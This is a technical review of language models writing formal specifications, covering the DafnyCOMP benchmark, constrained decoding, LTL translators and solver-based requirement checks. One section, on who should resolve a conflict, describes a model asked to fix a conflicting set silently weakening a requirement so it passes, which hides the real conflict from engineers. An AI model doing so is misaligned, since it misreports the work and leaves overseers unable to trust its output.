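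Language models do much worse when a program's functions depend on one another. *Local Success Does Not Compose*, a paper at the ICLR 2026 conference, introduces DafnyCOMP, a benchmark of 400 synthetic programs with two to five functions each. In 300 of them the functions form a chain, and in the rest they call one another in more varied patterns, but never in a circle. The model has to write specifications that let Dafny verify the whole program. In earlier single-function benchmarks, leading models of the time verified more than 58% of the programs, and over 99% of their output was well formed, but on DafnyCOMP they verified close to none. On the chains, the best model verified 2% of the programs when it had eight attempts at each, and most models stayed below 1%.

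The gap between the two kinds of benchmark is so wide that the connections between functions must cause much of the difficulty, even though the functions may not be equally hard. If a model gets each function right 58% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it should get five functions right about 7% of the time (0.58⁵). Over eight independent attempts, its chance of at least one success would be around 40%, so independent mistakes alone would not explain the gap.

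The paper names three recurring causes: specification fragility, a mismatch between implementation and proof, and unstable reasoning. Fragility can arise because Dafny checks calls against contracts alone, and a contract that is good enough for the function itself may be too weak for the program around it. For example, a function might limit a number to the range from 0 to 100 but have only the postcondition `0 <= r` for its result r. Dafny verifies the function. If another function then uses r to look up an entry in a table with 101 places, the program is safe, but the proof fails because the contract doesn't guarantee that r is at most 100. In a chain of five functions, one such omission is enough to make verification of the whole program fail.

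Such an omission is also hard for a repair loop to fix. Dafny reports the error in the function that uses the table, where the code and the contract may both be right, but the missing clause belongs in the function that limits the number. A loop that repairs only the place where the error appears will try to fix the wrong function. Working upwards through the program has a related weakness, since the system writes each contract before it reaches the callers that depend on it. AutoSpec compensates by going through the whole program again in each round. In SpecSyn, the model first drafts a plan for each part in ordinary language, taking into account the targets and the links between parts. Without the plans, the share of expert clauses that SpecSyn matched fell by about five percentage points, and without splitting the program at all, it fell by almost sixteen.

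## Do grammar and type rules make generated specifications more accurate?

Constrained decoding applies a grammar while the model is writing, blocking every continuation that would break the rules, whereas a repair loop checks the draft afterward. In principle, this guarantees that each finished formula is well formed. It is less clear how it affects whether the formula has the intended meaning, and experiments on temporal logic have given conflicting results.

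### Blocking illegal tokens

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software running the model draws one token and adds it to the text. Constrained decoding intervenes before the draw. As *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes, an incremental parser takes the unfinished text and the grammar and returns the set of tokens that may come next. A token is legal if the text, with that token added, can still grow into a complete string of the language. The software sets the probability of every other token to zero (the mask) and scales up the rest so that they add up to 1 (renormalisation). If p(t) is the model's probability for token t and L is the set of legal tokens, the new probability of a legal token is

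q(t) = p(t) / Σ p(u), summed over all u in L.

Suppose a model has written `G(moving →` and the declared propositions are *moving*, *closed* and *pressed*. The probabilities below are invented, and each name counts as one token.

| Next token | Model alone | Grammar that accepts any name | Grammar with declared names |
|---|---|---|---|
| `closed` | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| `locked` | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0 |
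| `pressed` | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| `)` | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

A grammar that accepts any name prevents only the bracket error. Restricting the grammar to the declared names also rules out the invented symbol `locked`. But `pressed` is a declared name, so G(moving → pressed) is still possible and becomes more likely. The grammar can't prevent wrong scope either, because both an opening bracket and `moving` are legal after G.

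The method needs access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide, so most experiments use open models. It can also be slow. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) notes that earlier methods took so long to prepare each grammar that they were impractical where the grammar changes often. A system that gives every requirement its own list of names needs a new grammar for each one, and the paper offers a faster algorithm for such cases.

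### Adding types

A fixed list of names is enough for LTL, but not for a program or a Dafny contract, where the available names change as the text grows. For example, a variable introduced by "for all i" exists only inside that clause. A name that is in scope can also have the wrong type. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) extends constrained decoding to cover both problems in TypeScript, a typed version of JavaScript.

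An ordinary type checker can't do this because it checks finished programs, and an unfinished expression may have the wrong type now but the right one a few tokens later. In one example, the model has declared `num` as a number and has just written `parseInt(num`. The function `parseInt` requires a string, so the system must reject a comma here but allow a full stop, because `num.toString()` is a string. It finds this out by searching for a chain of operations that leads from the type it has to the type it needs. It also rejects `ber`, which would turn `num` into the undeclared name `number`, and an opening bracket, which would call a number as if it were a function. Without the constraint, CodeLlama 34B passed the number to `parseInt` unchanged, and the program did not compile.

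Mündler and colleagues tested six open models of 2 to 34 billion parameters on short programming tasks from two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. On average, 94% of the compilation errors were type errors and 6% were syntax errors. When the models wrote functions from a description, type constraints removed about 75% of the compilation errors on HumanEval and 56% on MBPP. A perfect syntax constraint would have removed 9% and 5% of them.

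The share of programs that passed their unit tests rose much less, by 3.5% in relative terms. Qwen2.5 32B, for instance, went from 17 compilation errors to 2 on HumanEval, while its pass rate rose from 79.6% to 81.8%. Most of the programs the models wrote already compiled, so there were few for the constraint to fix. When the task was to repair programs that did not compile, the relative gain was 37%.

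These were programs, not specifications, but the same technique should work for contracts, whose clauses are typed expressions. It would block `0 <= y` where y is a list, but it would not help choose between `0 <= y` and `0 < y`, because both have the same type.

### What the mask does to the probabilities

The mask checks only whether a legal ending exists, not how likely the model is to reach it. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model that writes five binary digits, choosing 0 or 1 with equal probability for each digit. The grammar allows 00000 and the 16 strings that begin with 1. If the model wrote without the mask and illegal strings were discarded, each of the 17 legal strings would have a probability of 1/17. With the mask, 00000 has a probability of 1/2, because after an initial 0 every later digit must also be 0.

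A mask that allows only declared names can cause the same distortion. Suppose the declared names are `moving`, `closed` and `door_alarm`, and the correct formula is `G(moving → closed)`. Without the mask, the model would complete `G(moving →` with the undeclared name `door_shut` in 80% of cases, with `closed` in 19% and with `door_alarm` in 1%. The mask allows the token `door_` because a declared name begins with it, so the model writes it in 81% of cases. The mask then blocks `shut` and leaves only `alarm`, so all of these cases end in `G(moving → door_alarm)`. If the model had written without the mask and a name check had discarded the drafts with `door_shut`, 95% of the remaining formulas would have been correct. The mask has replaced an error that a name check can detect with one that no check on the formula alone can detect.

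Özgü and colleagues measured the distortion for SynCode, a widely used masking tool, with Mistral-7B and 14 grammars for formulas about binary numbers. To correct it, they multiply the probability of each legal token by the estimated chance that the model would produce a legal string if it continued from that token without the mask. For `door_` in the lift example, this chance is about 1 in 81. A small statistical model estimates it from the state of the parser. The correction brought the output four to five times closer to the model's own probabilities for legal strings, at about the speed of plain masking. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the language model under the mask, with rewards for complete outputs. Özgü and colleagues measured how closely the output matches the model's probabilities, but those probabilities may themselves favor incorrect specifications.

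Although the mask distorts probabilities, it never makes a complete legal string less likely. At each step, it divides the probability of each legal token by the total probability of all legal tokens, which is never more than 1. In the lift example, the right formula has a probability of 19% with or without the mask. An exact mask can therefore lower accuracy only if the grammar excludes right answers or text that would have led to them, such as reasoning written out before the formula.

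### A grammar in the prompt and a grammar in the decoder

A developer can also simply show the grammar to the model as part of the prompt, which guarantees nothing. Many systems do both, and it is easy to credit or blame the wrong one. Andresel and colleagues tested the two in LTLGuard, with 70 requirements and four open models of 4 to 14 billion parameters. They switched four components on and off:

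- the grammar in the prompt
- SynCode as the decoder
- retrieved examples, which are the stored pairs of requirement and formula most similar to the new requirement
- parser feedback, which returns syntax errors to the model

This comparison did not use LTLGuard's consistency check for sets of requirements. Each cell gives the percentage of formulas with the correct meaning, followed in brackets by the percentage with valid syntax.

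| Variant | Qwen2.5-14B | Mistral-Nemo-12B | Mistral-7B | Phi-3-Mini-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1: model alone | 68.5 (95.7) | 31.4 (51.4) | 7.1 (10.0) | 24.2 (47.1) |
| V2: prompt grammar | 34.2 (57.1) | 5.7 (17.1) | 1.4 (5.7) | 11.4 (35.7) |
| V3: prompt grammar, decoder | 50.0 (97.1) | 27.1 (85.7) | 5.7 (15.7) | 15.7 (55.7) |
| V4: prompt grammar, decoder, examples | 75.7 (95.7) | 67.1 (92.8) | 38.5 (87.1) | 60.0 (90.0) |
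| V5: prompt grammar, decoder, feedback | 52.8 (98.5) | 28.5 (85.7) | 7.1 (42.8) | 13.0 (65.7) |
| V6: decoder, examples, feedback | 78.6 (97.1) | 64.2 (92.8) | 40.0 (78.5) | 64.2 (91.4) |
| V7: all four | 74.2 (98.5) | 57.1 (92.8) | 38.5 (92.8) | 35.7 (92.8) |

For Qwen2.5-14B, using the prompt grammar and the decoder together raised the share of outputs with valid syntax from 95.7% to 97.1%, but lowered the share with correct meaning from 68.5% to 50.0%. The prompt grammar caused this drop. On its own, it cut the share with correct meaning to 34.2%, and adding the decoder brought it back up to 50.0%. In the other three models, the prompt grammar also reduced correct meaning, and the decoder recovered part of the loss.

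The prompt grammar made even the syntax worse. Perhaps these small models copied the notation of the grammar rules instead of applying them. Adding the prompt grammar to a system that already had the other three components (V6 to V7) also lowered the share of specifications with the correct meaning for all four models. Phi-3's share fell the most, but only when the prompt grammar was combined with parser feedback. It still reached 60.0% with the prompt grammar and no feedback.

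No variant used the decoder alone, so the table can't show whether it would have improved on the plain model. Even with the decoder, only 15.7% of Mistral-7B's formulas were valid, so the guarantee has limits in practice. Andresel and colleagues note that SynCode does not always produce a complete, correct result. A mask cannot make a model finish its formula before the length limit.

When more formulas parse, the parser can also become less useful for filtering out wrong ones. With Mistral-Nemo alone, 36 of the 70 formulas parsed, and 22 of those were right. With the prompt grammar and the decoder, 60 parsed and 19 were right. A user who trusted every formula that parsed would have accepted 14 wrong ones from Mistral-Nemo alone and 41 with the grammar and decoder added.

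A similar experiment found the reverse for both components. Choe, Sangeetha and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing, Saying, Solving*, built a system in which warehouse robots ask one another for help, and tested its translator on navigation instructions with the model Gemma 3 27B. Each test used 500 instructions, and the researchers ran it three times. With 20 examples in the prompt, accuracy was as follows:

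| | No decoder constraint | Decoder constraint |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt grammar | 86.0% | 72.3% |
| Prompt grammar | 89.7% | 76.7% |

Here the grammar in the prompt improved accuracy slightly, while the decoder reduced it considerably. With only 5 examples, accuracy was lower throughout, but the grammar still raised it and the decoder still lowered it.

Choe and colleagues treat the loss as a known drawback of constrained generation, but the distortion described above cannot explain it. With 20 examples, all the formulas were valid LTL even without the decoder, so a decoder that allowed all of LTL would have had nothing to block. The grammar must have been narrower than LTL or have required formulas to be written in a particular way. Their sample grammar is restricted in both ways. It limits how deeply operators can be nested, has no "not" or "next", and prescribes the characters around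 each operator. If the grammar in the experiment was similar, the decoder would have pushed the model away from correct formulas. A developer can test for this by running known correct formulas through the grammar before using it as a mask.

The difference in results from including the grammar in the prompt is harder to explain. Gemma 3 27B is about twice the size of the largest model in LTLGuard, and it always had examples of how to apply the rules.

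### Examples as a source of meaning

Retrieved examples had a much larger effect in LTLGuard than either use of the grammar. Adding them to a setup that already used the grammar in the prompt and the decoder (V3 to V4) raised the share of formulas with the correct meaning by 26 to 44 percentage points. For Qwen2.5-14B, the share rose from 50.0% to 75.7%. Each stored example has placeholders instead of names, so the search matches sentences by form. Unlike a grammar, an example shows which formula goes with which kind of sentence.

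The results therefore depend on which examples are stored. Andresel and colleagues ran V6 with Qwen2.5-14B on the 36 hard sentences from nl2spec. It translated 75.0% of them correctly, compared with 44.4% for Codex on its first attempt and 86.1% for Codex with a user correcting fragments. But 15 of the 137 stored examples had the same form as 15 of the 36 test sentences. After the researchers removed these examples, accuracy fell to 50.0%, although 97.2% of the formulas were still valid. Some of the remaining errors were defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. Counting such readings as correct raises accuracy to 63.9% without the overlapping examples and 77.8% with them.

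In one of the sentences, a stored example settled an ambiguity. "Whenever a and b do not hold, c holds eventually" can apply when a and b are both false, or when at least one is false. The benchmark's answer uses the second reading, G(¬(a ∧ b) → F c). LTLGuard gave this formula when the store contained a near-duplicate with that answer, and G((¬a ∧ ¬b) → F c) when it did not. When the researchers changed the stored answer, the output changed with it. This dependence on stored examples inflates the score on a benchmark, but it is useful in a company with its own conventions, because a reviewed set of examples can record how its engineers read such sentences.

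Rewording a requirement could still lead to a formula that followed the rules but had the wrong meaning. V6 correctly translated "Every message is eventually delivered" as `G(message → F delivered)`, but it translated "No message is left undelivered" as `G(delivered)`, which requires a delivery at every moment.

### Models trained on the notation

The models in LTLGuard had no special training in temporal logic. *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs* (English, Simon and colleagues, 2025) describes GraFT, a translator trained with the mask in place. During training, the model predicts each token of the correct formula, and the loss is −log of the probability it gives that token. GraFT sets the probability of illegal tokens to zero before computing the loss, so the model learns only to choose among legal ones.

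Masking tokens that the grammar rules out lowers the loss even for an untrained model, because the right token has fewer competitors, so evidence that masking helps must come from accuracy on new sentences. With 500 training examples, GraFT reached 97.7%, 91.5% and 85.0% on three sets of robot instructions, while an earlier system, NL2TL, reached 93.0%, 83.8% and 80.4%. But GraFT also finds the propositions in a sentence differently, and it applies the mask in both training and use, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of masking during decoding. When English and colleagues trained GraFT on two of the sets and tested it on navigation instructions from the third, it got 21.2% right, compared with 14.6% for NL2TL.

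The test of NeuroNL2LTL, Quansah and Bonnah's system, is cleaner and uses harder material. Its corpus, VERIFY, contains 218,871 requirement-formula pairs from 13 domains, including aerospace, medical devices and banking transactions. A 3-billion-parameter model, also trained on the checker's verdicts, translates each requirement into an intermediate language that writes the logic in English words. G(moving → closed) becomes "always, if moving, then closed", and the wrongly scoped G moving → closed becomes "if always, moving, then closed". A parser then converts this text into LTL by fixed rules.

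The printed rules contain no brackets, so "p or q and r" could stand for two different formulas. The working system evidently has brackets, because its repair step balances them. Quansah and Bonnah converted 15 million formulas into the intermediate language and back, and each result was equivalent to the original. Any error in meaning must therefore arise when the model writes the intermediate text.

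The model also needs the definitions of the propositions. Without them, "the sensor must eventually calibrate after detecting an obstacle" could be either G(q → F s) or G(p → F r), depending on which letter stands for calibration.

Quansah and Bonnah removed one component at a time. The last column of the table divides the third column by the second.

| Version | Well formed | Equivalent to the reference | Equivalent, as a share of the well-formed |
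|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93.7% | 27.8% | 29.7% |
| No grammar constraint | 86.8% | 25.3% | 29.1% |
| No intermediate language | 78.4% | 16.7% | 21.3% |
| No domain definitions | 92.8% | 19.3% | 20.8% |

The grammar constraint increased the number of well-formed formulas, but the share of those that were correct hardly changed. The constraint appears to have turned malformed drafts into formulas about as likely to be correct as the others. Its effect might have been larger without the repair step, which fixes some of the same errors. The domain definitions had almost no effect on syntax but a large effect on meaning.

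The row for the intermediate language combines two changes. Quansah and Bonnah considered grammar constraints infeasible for raw LTL, so they removed the mask along with the intermediate language. LTLGuard applies a mask to raw LTL, so testing the mask without the intermediate language would have been possible. But the mask added only 2.5 points in the full system, so most of the 11.1-point loss probably comes from removing the intermediate language.

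### Translators that can only write legal formulas

If a translator can produce only well-formed formulas over permitted symbols, any errors it makes are errors of meaning. Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026) built two translators of this kind for robots in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*. The translators use a small classifier, which chooses from a list of options instead of generating text.

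One of the translators answers a fixed catalogue of questions, such as whether the robot must avoid a place and which place that is, and inserts the answers into ready-made formulas. Its accuracy therefore cannot exceed the share of intended formulas that the catalogue covers. For 678 instructions to a mobile robot, the catalogue covered 99.4% of the reference formulas, but the translator got only 80.0% right, so nearly all its errors were wrong choices among available formulas. On commands for a mine rover, with a catalogue designed to cover every command, it reached 95.4%. The best of five small language models fine-tuned on the same data reached 83.6%.

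The other translator builds nested formulas from the outside in. For example, one instruction tells the robot to avoid parking lot 2 after any visit to street 5 until it reaches house 4. The translator chooses G, then the arrow inside it, then *street_5* and U for the two sides of the arrow, and continues until no gaps remain. It can fill each gap only with an operator or one of the sentence's propositions. Schön and colleagues tested it on 1,992 sentences whose formulas had structures absent from the training data.

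With 4,680 training sentences, the translator got 44.1% right, and in the run that the researchers examined, 96% of the errors had the operators arranged incorrectly. Training on generated sentences with more varied structures raised accuracy to 66.3%. The grammatical guarantee was the same before and after, so the whole gain came from the training data. The best fine-tuned language model, which wrote its formulas without the grammatical constraint, reached 52.2%. It also differs from the translator in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure the constraint's effect. Two much larger models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, got 74.0% and 73.3% of the same sentences right. They also wrote without the constraint, with rules and examples in the prompt but no fine-tuning.

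## How many wrong or contradictory requirements does a satisfiability check catch?

A satisfiability checker detects formulas that contradict themselves or rule nothing out, and it needs only the formula. A grammar cannot prevent these faults, because a formula can have either one and still be well-formed. The checker catches a minority of the errors in single formulas written by a language model. When given a set of requirements, it can also find conflicts between them, but a satisfiable set can still be badly wrong.

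### One formula at a time

To decide whether an LTL formula is satisfiable, a checker first translates it into a Büchi automaton. The automaton has finitely many states, some of them marked as accepting, and each transition between states has a condition on the propositions. It accepts a trace if reading the trace can take the automaton through an accepting state infinitely often. Because there are finitely many states, this requires an accepting state that is reachable from the start and lies on a loop, so the checker searches for one. If it finds one, following the path to the loop and then repeating the loop forever gives a trace that satisfies the formula. Otherwise, the automaton accepts no trace and the formula is a contradiction.

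The automaton for F moving, for example, has two states, "waiting" and "done". It can stay in "waiting" whatever happens, and it can go to "done", the accepting state, when the lift moves. From there it loops forever, so the formula is satisfiable. Adding G ¬moving puts the condition ¬moving on every transition. The step from "waiting" to "done" then requires the lift both to move and not to move, so the automaton can't reach "done" and is empty.

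Quansah and Bonnah applied both tests to the output of their translator, NeuroNL2LTL. Of all its outputs, 86.2% were well formed, satisfiable and non-trivial, but only 27.8% were equivalent to the reference formula. The parser and the solver together caught 28.4% of the wrong outputs, and the other 71.6% were satisfiable and non-trivial.

The researchers examined 100 of these missed errors by hand. In 41% the formula had the wrong logical scope, and in 28% it confused similar operators, such as until and weak until. Another 17% had a wrong, missing or invented proposition, 9% came from misreading what the propositions stood for in the domain, and 5% had other faults. One example of wrong scope is (p U q) → r instead of p U (q → r). If only p and q hold at the first moment and nothing holds afterwards, the trace violates the first formula but satisfies the second. Both formulas are satisfiable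 and non-trivial, so they pass both tests. A comparison with the declared list would catch the invented propositions, but Quansah and Bonnah do not count them separately.

### What filtering and repair gain

What matters to a user is how many of the accepted formulas are right. Let p be the share of right formulas before filtering and c the share of wrong ones that the filter removes. Suppose also that the filter removes nothing right, which holds here as long as the reference formulas are themselves satisfiable and non-trivial. The filter then removes a share (1 − p)c of all formulas and accepts the rest. The right ones are all among those accepted, so the share right among accepted outputs is

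p / (1 − (1 − p)c).

With p = 0.278 and c = 0.284, this is 0.278 / 0.795, or about 35%. The paper's overall pass rate gives a lower answer, 0.278 / 0.862, or about 32%. The results differ because two tables in the paper imply different amounts of rejection. One classifies the errors, and the other gives the share of formulas that passed each stage:

| Reason for rejection | Share of all outputs, from the table of errors | Share of all outputs, from the pass rates |
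|---|---|---|
| Malformed | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| Contradictory | 8.9% | 3.0% |
| Trivial | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Total | 20.5% | 13.5% |

(The stated pass rate of 86.2% would make the last total 13.8%.) Most of the disagreement concerns contradictions. By either count, about two thirds of the formulas that reach the user are wrong.

For 90% of accepted formulas to be right, a filter behind this translator would have to remove about 96% of the errors. A better translator would help more than a slightly better filter: with p = 0.8 and the same c, about 85% of accepted formulas would be right. But c is unlikely to stay the same, because it depends on which mistakes the translator makes, and the filter will catch few errors from a model that seldom contradicts itself.

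NeuroNL2LTL tries to repair a rejected formula before discarding it. It first applies simple rules that add or remove brackets, insert missing operators and fix keywords, such as changing "eventual" to "eventually". If these rules fail, a small neural network edits the formula's syntax tree. About 10.5% of outputs needed repair, and the system repaired 87.3% of them. But only 18.4% of the repaired formulas matched the reference, compared with 29.1% of those that needed no repair.

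The repaired cases were probably harder to begin with, as Quansah and Bonnah suggest. Repair can also produce a formula with the wrong meaning. If a model writes G moving → closed) without the opening bracket, inserting the bracket after G gives the right formula, but deleting the last bracket gives the wrongly scoped one. Both formulas parse, and the system accepts whichever it tries first.

Repaired formulas make up about 9% of the output, so they contribute roughly 1.7 of the 27.8 percentage points. Removing the repair module lowered the score by 3.7 points. The module also influences the model's training, which may account for the rest of that drop. Repaired formulas are less likely to be right than untouched ones, so a system should at least mark them for the reader.

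### Conflicts between requirements

To check a set of requirements, the solver joins all the formulas with "and" and looks for one trace that satisfies all of them. If there is none, it can look for an unsatisfiable core, which is a subset of the requirements that no trace satisfies. One simple method removes each requirement in turn and puts it back only if the others are satisfiable without it. The requirements that remain form a minimal core, which becomes satisfiable if any one of them is dropped. An engineer can then compare a few sentences instead of a whole document. A set can have several cores, so resolving one conflict may leave others.

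Andresel and colleagues tried this in LTLGuard with three requirements: "every request must be granted", "requests will not be granted" and "some request will be made". The model translated them as

G(request → F granted) ∧ G(¬granted) ∧ F(request).

The solver found the three formulas unsatisfiable together. Any two of them can be true at once, so the conflict involves all three, and it was already present in the English requirements. The researchers then reworded the second requirement in five ways with nearly the same meaning.

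| Second requirement | What the model wrote | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| "requests will not be granted", "requests are not granted" | G(¬granted) | Real conflict found |
| "no request shall be granted", "requests shall not be granted" | G(¬request) | Conflict found, but the translation caused it |
| "requests are never granted", "requests will never be granted" | G(¬granted), joined to the others by "or" | Conflict missed |

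In the second row, the model wrote that nobody ever makes a request. This directly contradicts F(request), so the core now consists of two formulas. A reader who compares them with the English can see that the model mistranslated the second requirement. But the verdict alone doesn't distinguish this error from the real conflict, because both are unsatisfiable.

In the third row, each formula was right, but they were joined with "or", so the whole was satisfiable if any one of them was. This happened in the variant of LTLGuard without the grammar in its prompt; the variant with the grammar used "and". The mistake would be easy to prevent by having ordinary software join the formulas.

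The test used one set of three requirements and five rewordings of it. All six versions were inconsistent in English, so the results don't show how often the method would wrongly flag consistent requirements.

### Conflicts that wait for a condition

The satisfiability check caught the conflict in LTLGuard's example only because the third requirement is that someone will make a request, which few engineers would think to write down. Without it, the other two requirements are satisfiable together, provided no one ever makes a request. But a real system can't stop people from making requests, so it could not meet both.

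A realizability check would find this conflict. *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (2025) describes realizability as a game in which the environment and the system take turns. The environment sets its propositions, here *request*, and the system responds by setting its own, here *granted*. The system wins if the resulting infinite trace satisfies the specification. The specification is realizable if the system has a strategy that wins whatever the environment does. The example is unrealizable because the environment can win by making a single request.

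*Realizability Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of robot controllers, notes that for full LTL, the time needed to construct a system that meets the specification whatever its environment does can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. A specification can also pass the realizability check and still allow a system that doesn't do its job. Many specifications require the system to do its job only if the environment behaves as assumed, and sometimes the system itself can make the assumption false. For example, a robot might be required to deliver parcels only if a corridor keeps becoming clear. If the robot can park in the corridor, it meets the specification without delivering anything. The paper's tool detects specifications that allow this and can reduce the assumptions involved to a core.

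A precaution that takes less work is to check the set again while assuming that a rule's condition holds. *Requirements analysis*, which describes a feature of Amazon's coding tool Kiro, illustrates this with five rules for an order system. One rule places an order on backorder if the goods are out of stock, and another forbids all backorders. The two are compatible as long as nobody orders anything that is out of stock. When the solver also assumes that someone does, it reports a contradiction and returns those two rules. A less obvious case arises when a customer resubmits an order that was cancelled and refunded. If the goods are in stock, one rule requires the system to fulfil the order and another forbids it. If they are out of stock, the two backorder rules conflict again.

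Requirements for safety equipment are mostly such conditional rules, so plain satisfiability is a weak test for them. In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, Hall and Eiers (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 translate 64 safety requirements for a haemodialysis machine, which cleans a patient's blood, into formulas for the solver Z3. They then wrote a faulty version of each requirement, with a changed threshold, a weakened condition or a wrong action, and substituted the faulty versions into the set one at a time.

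All 64 faulty sets remained satisfiable, so the consistency check caught none of the faults. In one set, the original requirement was to disconnect the patient and sound an alarm if the dialysis fluid fell below 33 °C, and the faulty version required the opposite. Both versions are satisfied when the fluid is warm enough. Comparing each faulty formula with the original revealed 63 of the 64 faults, but that comparison requires a trusted original.

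Hall and Eiers also tested whether each requirement was redundant, meaning that the others already implied it. The solver flagged two of the original 64. The first is that the machine must stop the blood pump and sound an alarm if the venous pressure falls below its lower limit. A different requirement is that the pressure must always be at least 22.5 mmHg above that limit, and if that holds, the condition for the alarm never arises. The second flagged requirement covers what the machine must do when the fluid's conductivity leaves its permitted range, which another requirement forbids.

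In both cases, the likely cause is that the formula treats a normal operating range as always holding, so the emergency rule can never apply. A simpler vacuity check had missed this. It tested whether each of the 39 conditional requirements could ever apply given only background facts, such as that flow rates are not negative, and all 39 passed. The solver has to consider the other requirements as well to find that the pressure alarm can never trigger. Hall and Eiers treat such a result as a reason for an engineer to review the requirements, since one requirement may exclude a condition on purpose.

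### Who should resolve a conflict?

LTLGuard shows the engineer the conflicting requirements and their core. It also sends the core back to the language model, which tries to remove the conflict. This second step may hide a real contradiction in the English requirements. If they conflict, every faithful translation is unsatisfiable, so a model that returns a satisfiable set must have changed the meaning of at least one requirement. In the request example, it could write G(¬granted) as F(¬granted), a weaker formula that requires at least one moment without a grant. The new set would pass the check, and the engineer would never learn that the customer's requirements conflict.

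Automatic repair is the right response when the translation caused the conflict, as with G(¬request), but the result of the satisfiability check does not show whether it did. Andresel and colleagues tested only whether the system detects conflicts, not what the model does to remove them.

The usual reply is that the core should go to a person. Kiro presents it as a choice between keeping the requirement as it is and changing it in a stated way. The user can then decide which rule takes priority, or narrow one of them. But users can also let a language model choose, and then the objection applies again.

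People may need help understanding the result of a check. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) reports two small trials with social, legal and ethical rules for a system's behavior. In each trial, participants working by hand had resolved two of four rules when time ran out. With explanations from a language model, they resolved all four, in 12.5 minutes in one trial and 25 in the other. Two trials are too few to measure the benefit, and the table of results does not show whether the solutions matched what the people who wrote the rules wanted.

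A person also needs to be able to trust the formulas in the core. *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models* (Wang, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how accurate such formulas are for industrial requirements. The paper's system, SpecVerify, uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet to translate requirements into C assertions, which the model checker ESBMC then tests against the program. The paper evaluates SpecVerify on 58 requirements for nine aerospace systems from a Lockheed Martin benchmark, including an airspeed monitor and a guidance algorithm for drones.

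Of the model's 58 translations, 46 (79%) were logically equivalent to properties that specialists had written by hand for CoCoSim, a NASA verification tool. The specialists had formalized only 54 of the requirements, so four of the other 12 translations probably had nothing to match. Without those four, the rate is 85%. Even at that rate, if mistakes are independent, nearly 40% of groups of three requirements would contain at least one mistranslation (1 − 0.85³). An engineer who receives a core of three should therefore compare the formulas with the English before changing the requirements.

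SpecVerify also made some mistakes that no consistency check could find. In one pair of requirements, the model swapped the assertions, so that each tested the other requirement. The swap left the set of formulas unchanged, and so its satisfiability too. In another case, the model followed a document that described any difference between three redundant signals as an error, whereas the program took a majority vote. The specialists made mistakes too. A wrong connection caused one of their properties to ignore inputs above 50, an error that SpecVerify avoided.

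SpecVerify finished verifying 27 of the 58 requirements (46.5%), the same number as CoCoSim. Thirteen of the 27 belong to one system used as a training case for all the tools. Wang and colleagues attribute most of the incomplete cases to solver timeouts, not to wrong assertions. Their results table lists no false positives and two false negatives for SpecVerify, and two false positives and six false negatives for CoCoSim. The table shows a difference of four false negatives, but the paper's conclusion gives it as six.

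### Larger sets of requirements

Teams on a large project often use different names for the same quantity, which can hide a conflict from the solver. Liu, Tyszberowicz and Beckert give the example of a car's brakes in *Observable Consistency Checking across Requirements and Models*. The mechanical specification limits "pedal effort" to between 0 and 300 newtons, while the electronic one requires the "measured pedal force" to be between 400 and 500. A solver treats these as two unrelated variables, so it can satisfy both requirements. Their tool, RAG4C (2026), uses a language model to extract the quantities and limits, groups names with similar meanings, and adds an equation for each group. Z3 then reports that the two requirements conflict.

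Grouping errors affect the result, since a missed synonym hides a conflict and a false one creates a false conflict. On seven synthetic documents of up to 21 requirements, RAG4C agreed with the experts every time, while ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, without a solver, agreed with them on five. In one document, both models reported a conflict between a 5 Nm limit on steering wheel torque and a sensor range of up to 4.8 Nm for motor torque. These are different quantities, so both requirements can hold.

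A program that always answered "inconsistent" would also have scored seven out of seven, because, according to the paper, every synthetic document contained at least one deliberate inconsistency. The tool can handle large sets of requirements. It processed 3,000 synthetic ones in about seven minutes, with very little of that time spent in the solver. It also checked 151 requirements from a European research project on electric vehicles and found them consistent, as did both language models. Liu and colleagues can show values that satisfy all the constraints extracted from that set, which proves that the formulas are consistent. The requirements could still conflict if the model missed a limit or failed to link two names during extraction.

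The largest recent study, Volkenandt and Rumpe's *Natural Language Inference for Consistency Checking in Requirements Engineering*, used no solver. They had GPT-4o write contradictory and reworded versions of 2,497 real German automotive requirements. From these they built 21,627 pairs. In a third of the pairs the requirements contradicted each other, in a third one implied the other, and in a third they were unrelated. In results published in April 2026, GPT-4o classified 97.4% of the test pairs correctly. All the models made more mistakes when the wording of the two requirements differed more.

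These pairs are easier to check than a real document. Volkenandt and Rumpe left out conflicts that need three requirements, such as the one in LTLGuard's example, and conflicts that depend on context from elsewhere in the document. Contradictions are also far rarer in practice than one pair in three. Checking 2,497 requirements pair by pair would take about 3.1 million comparisons, and a model that wrongly flagged 1% of them would produce about 31,000 false alarms. A solver checks the whole set at once and covers conflicts among any number of requirements.

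Whether two requirements contradict each other can depend on how they are translated into formulas. In the study's sample pair, one requirement is to design a part for a minimum oil temperature of −35 °C, and the other is to design it for −25 °C. These conflict if the formulas fix the design temperature at exactly these values, but not if the formulas require the part to withstand temperatures down to these values, because a part built for −35 °C then satisfies both.

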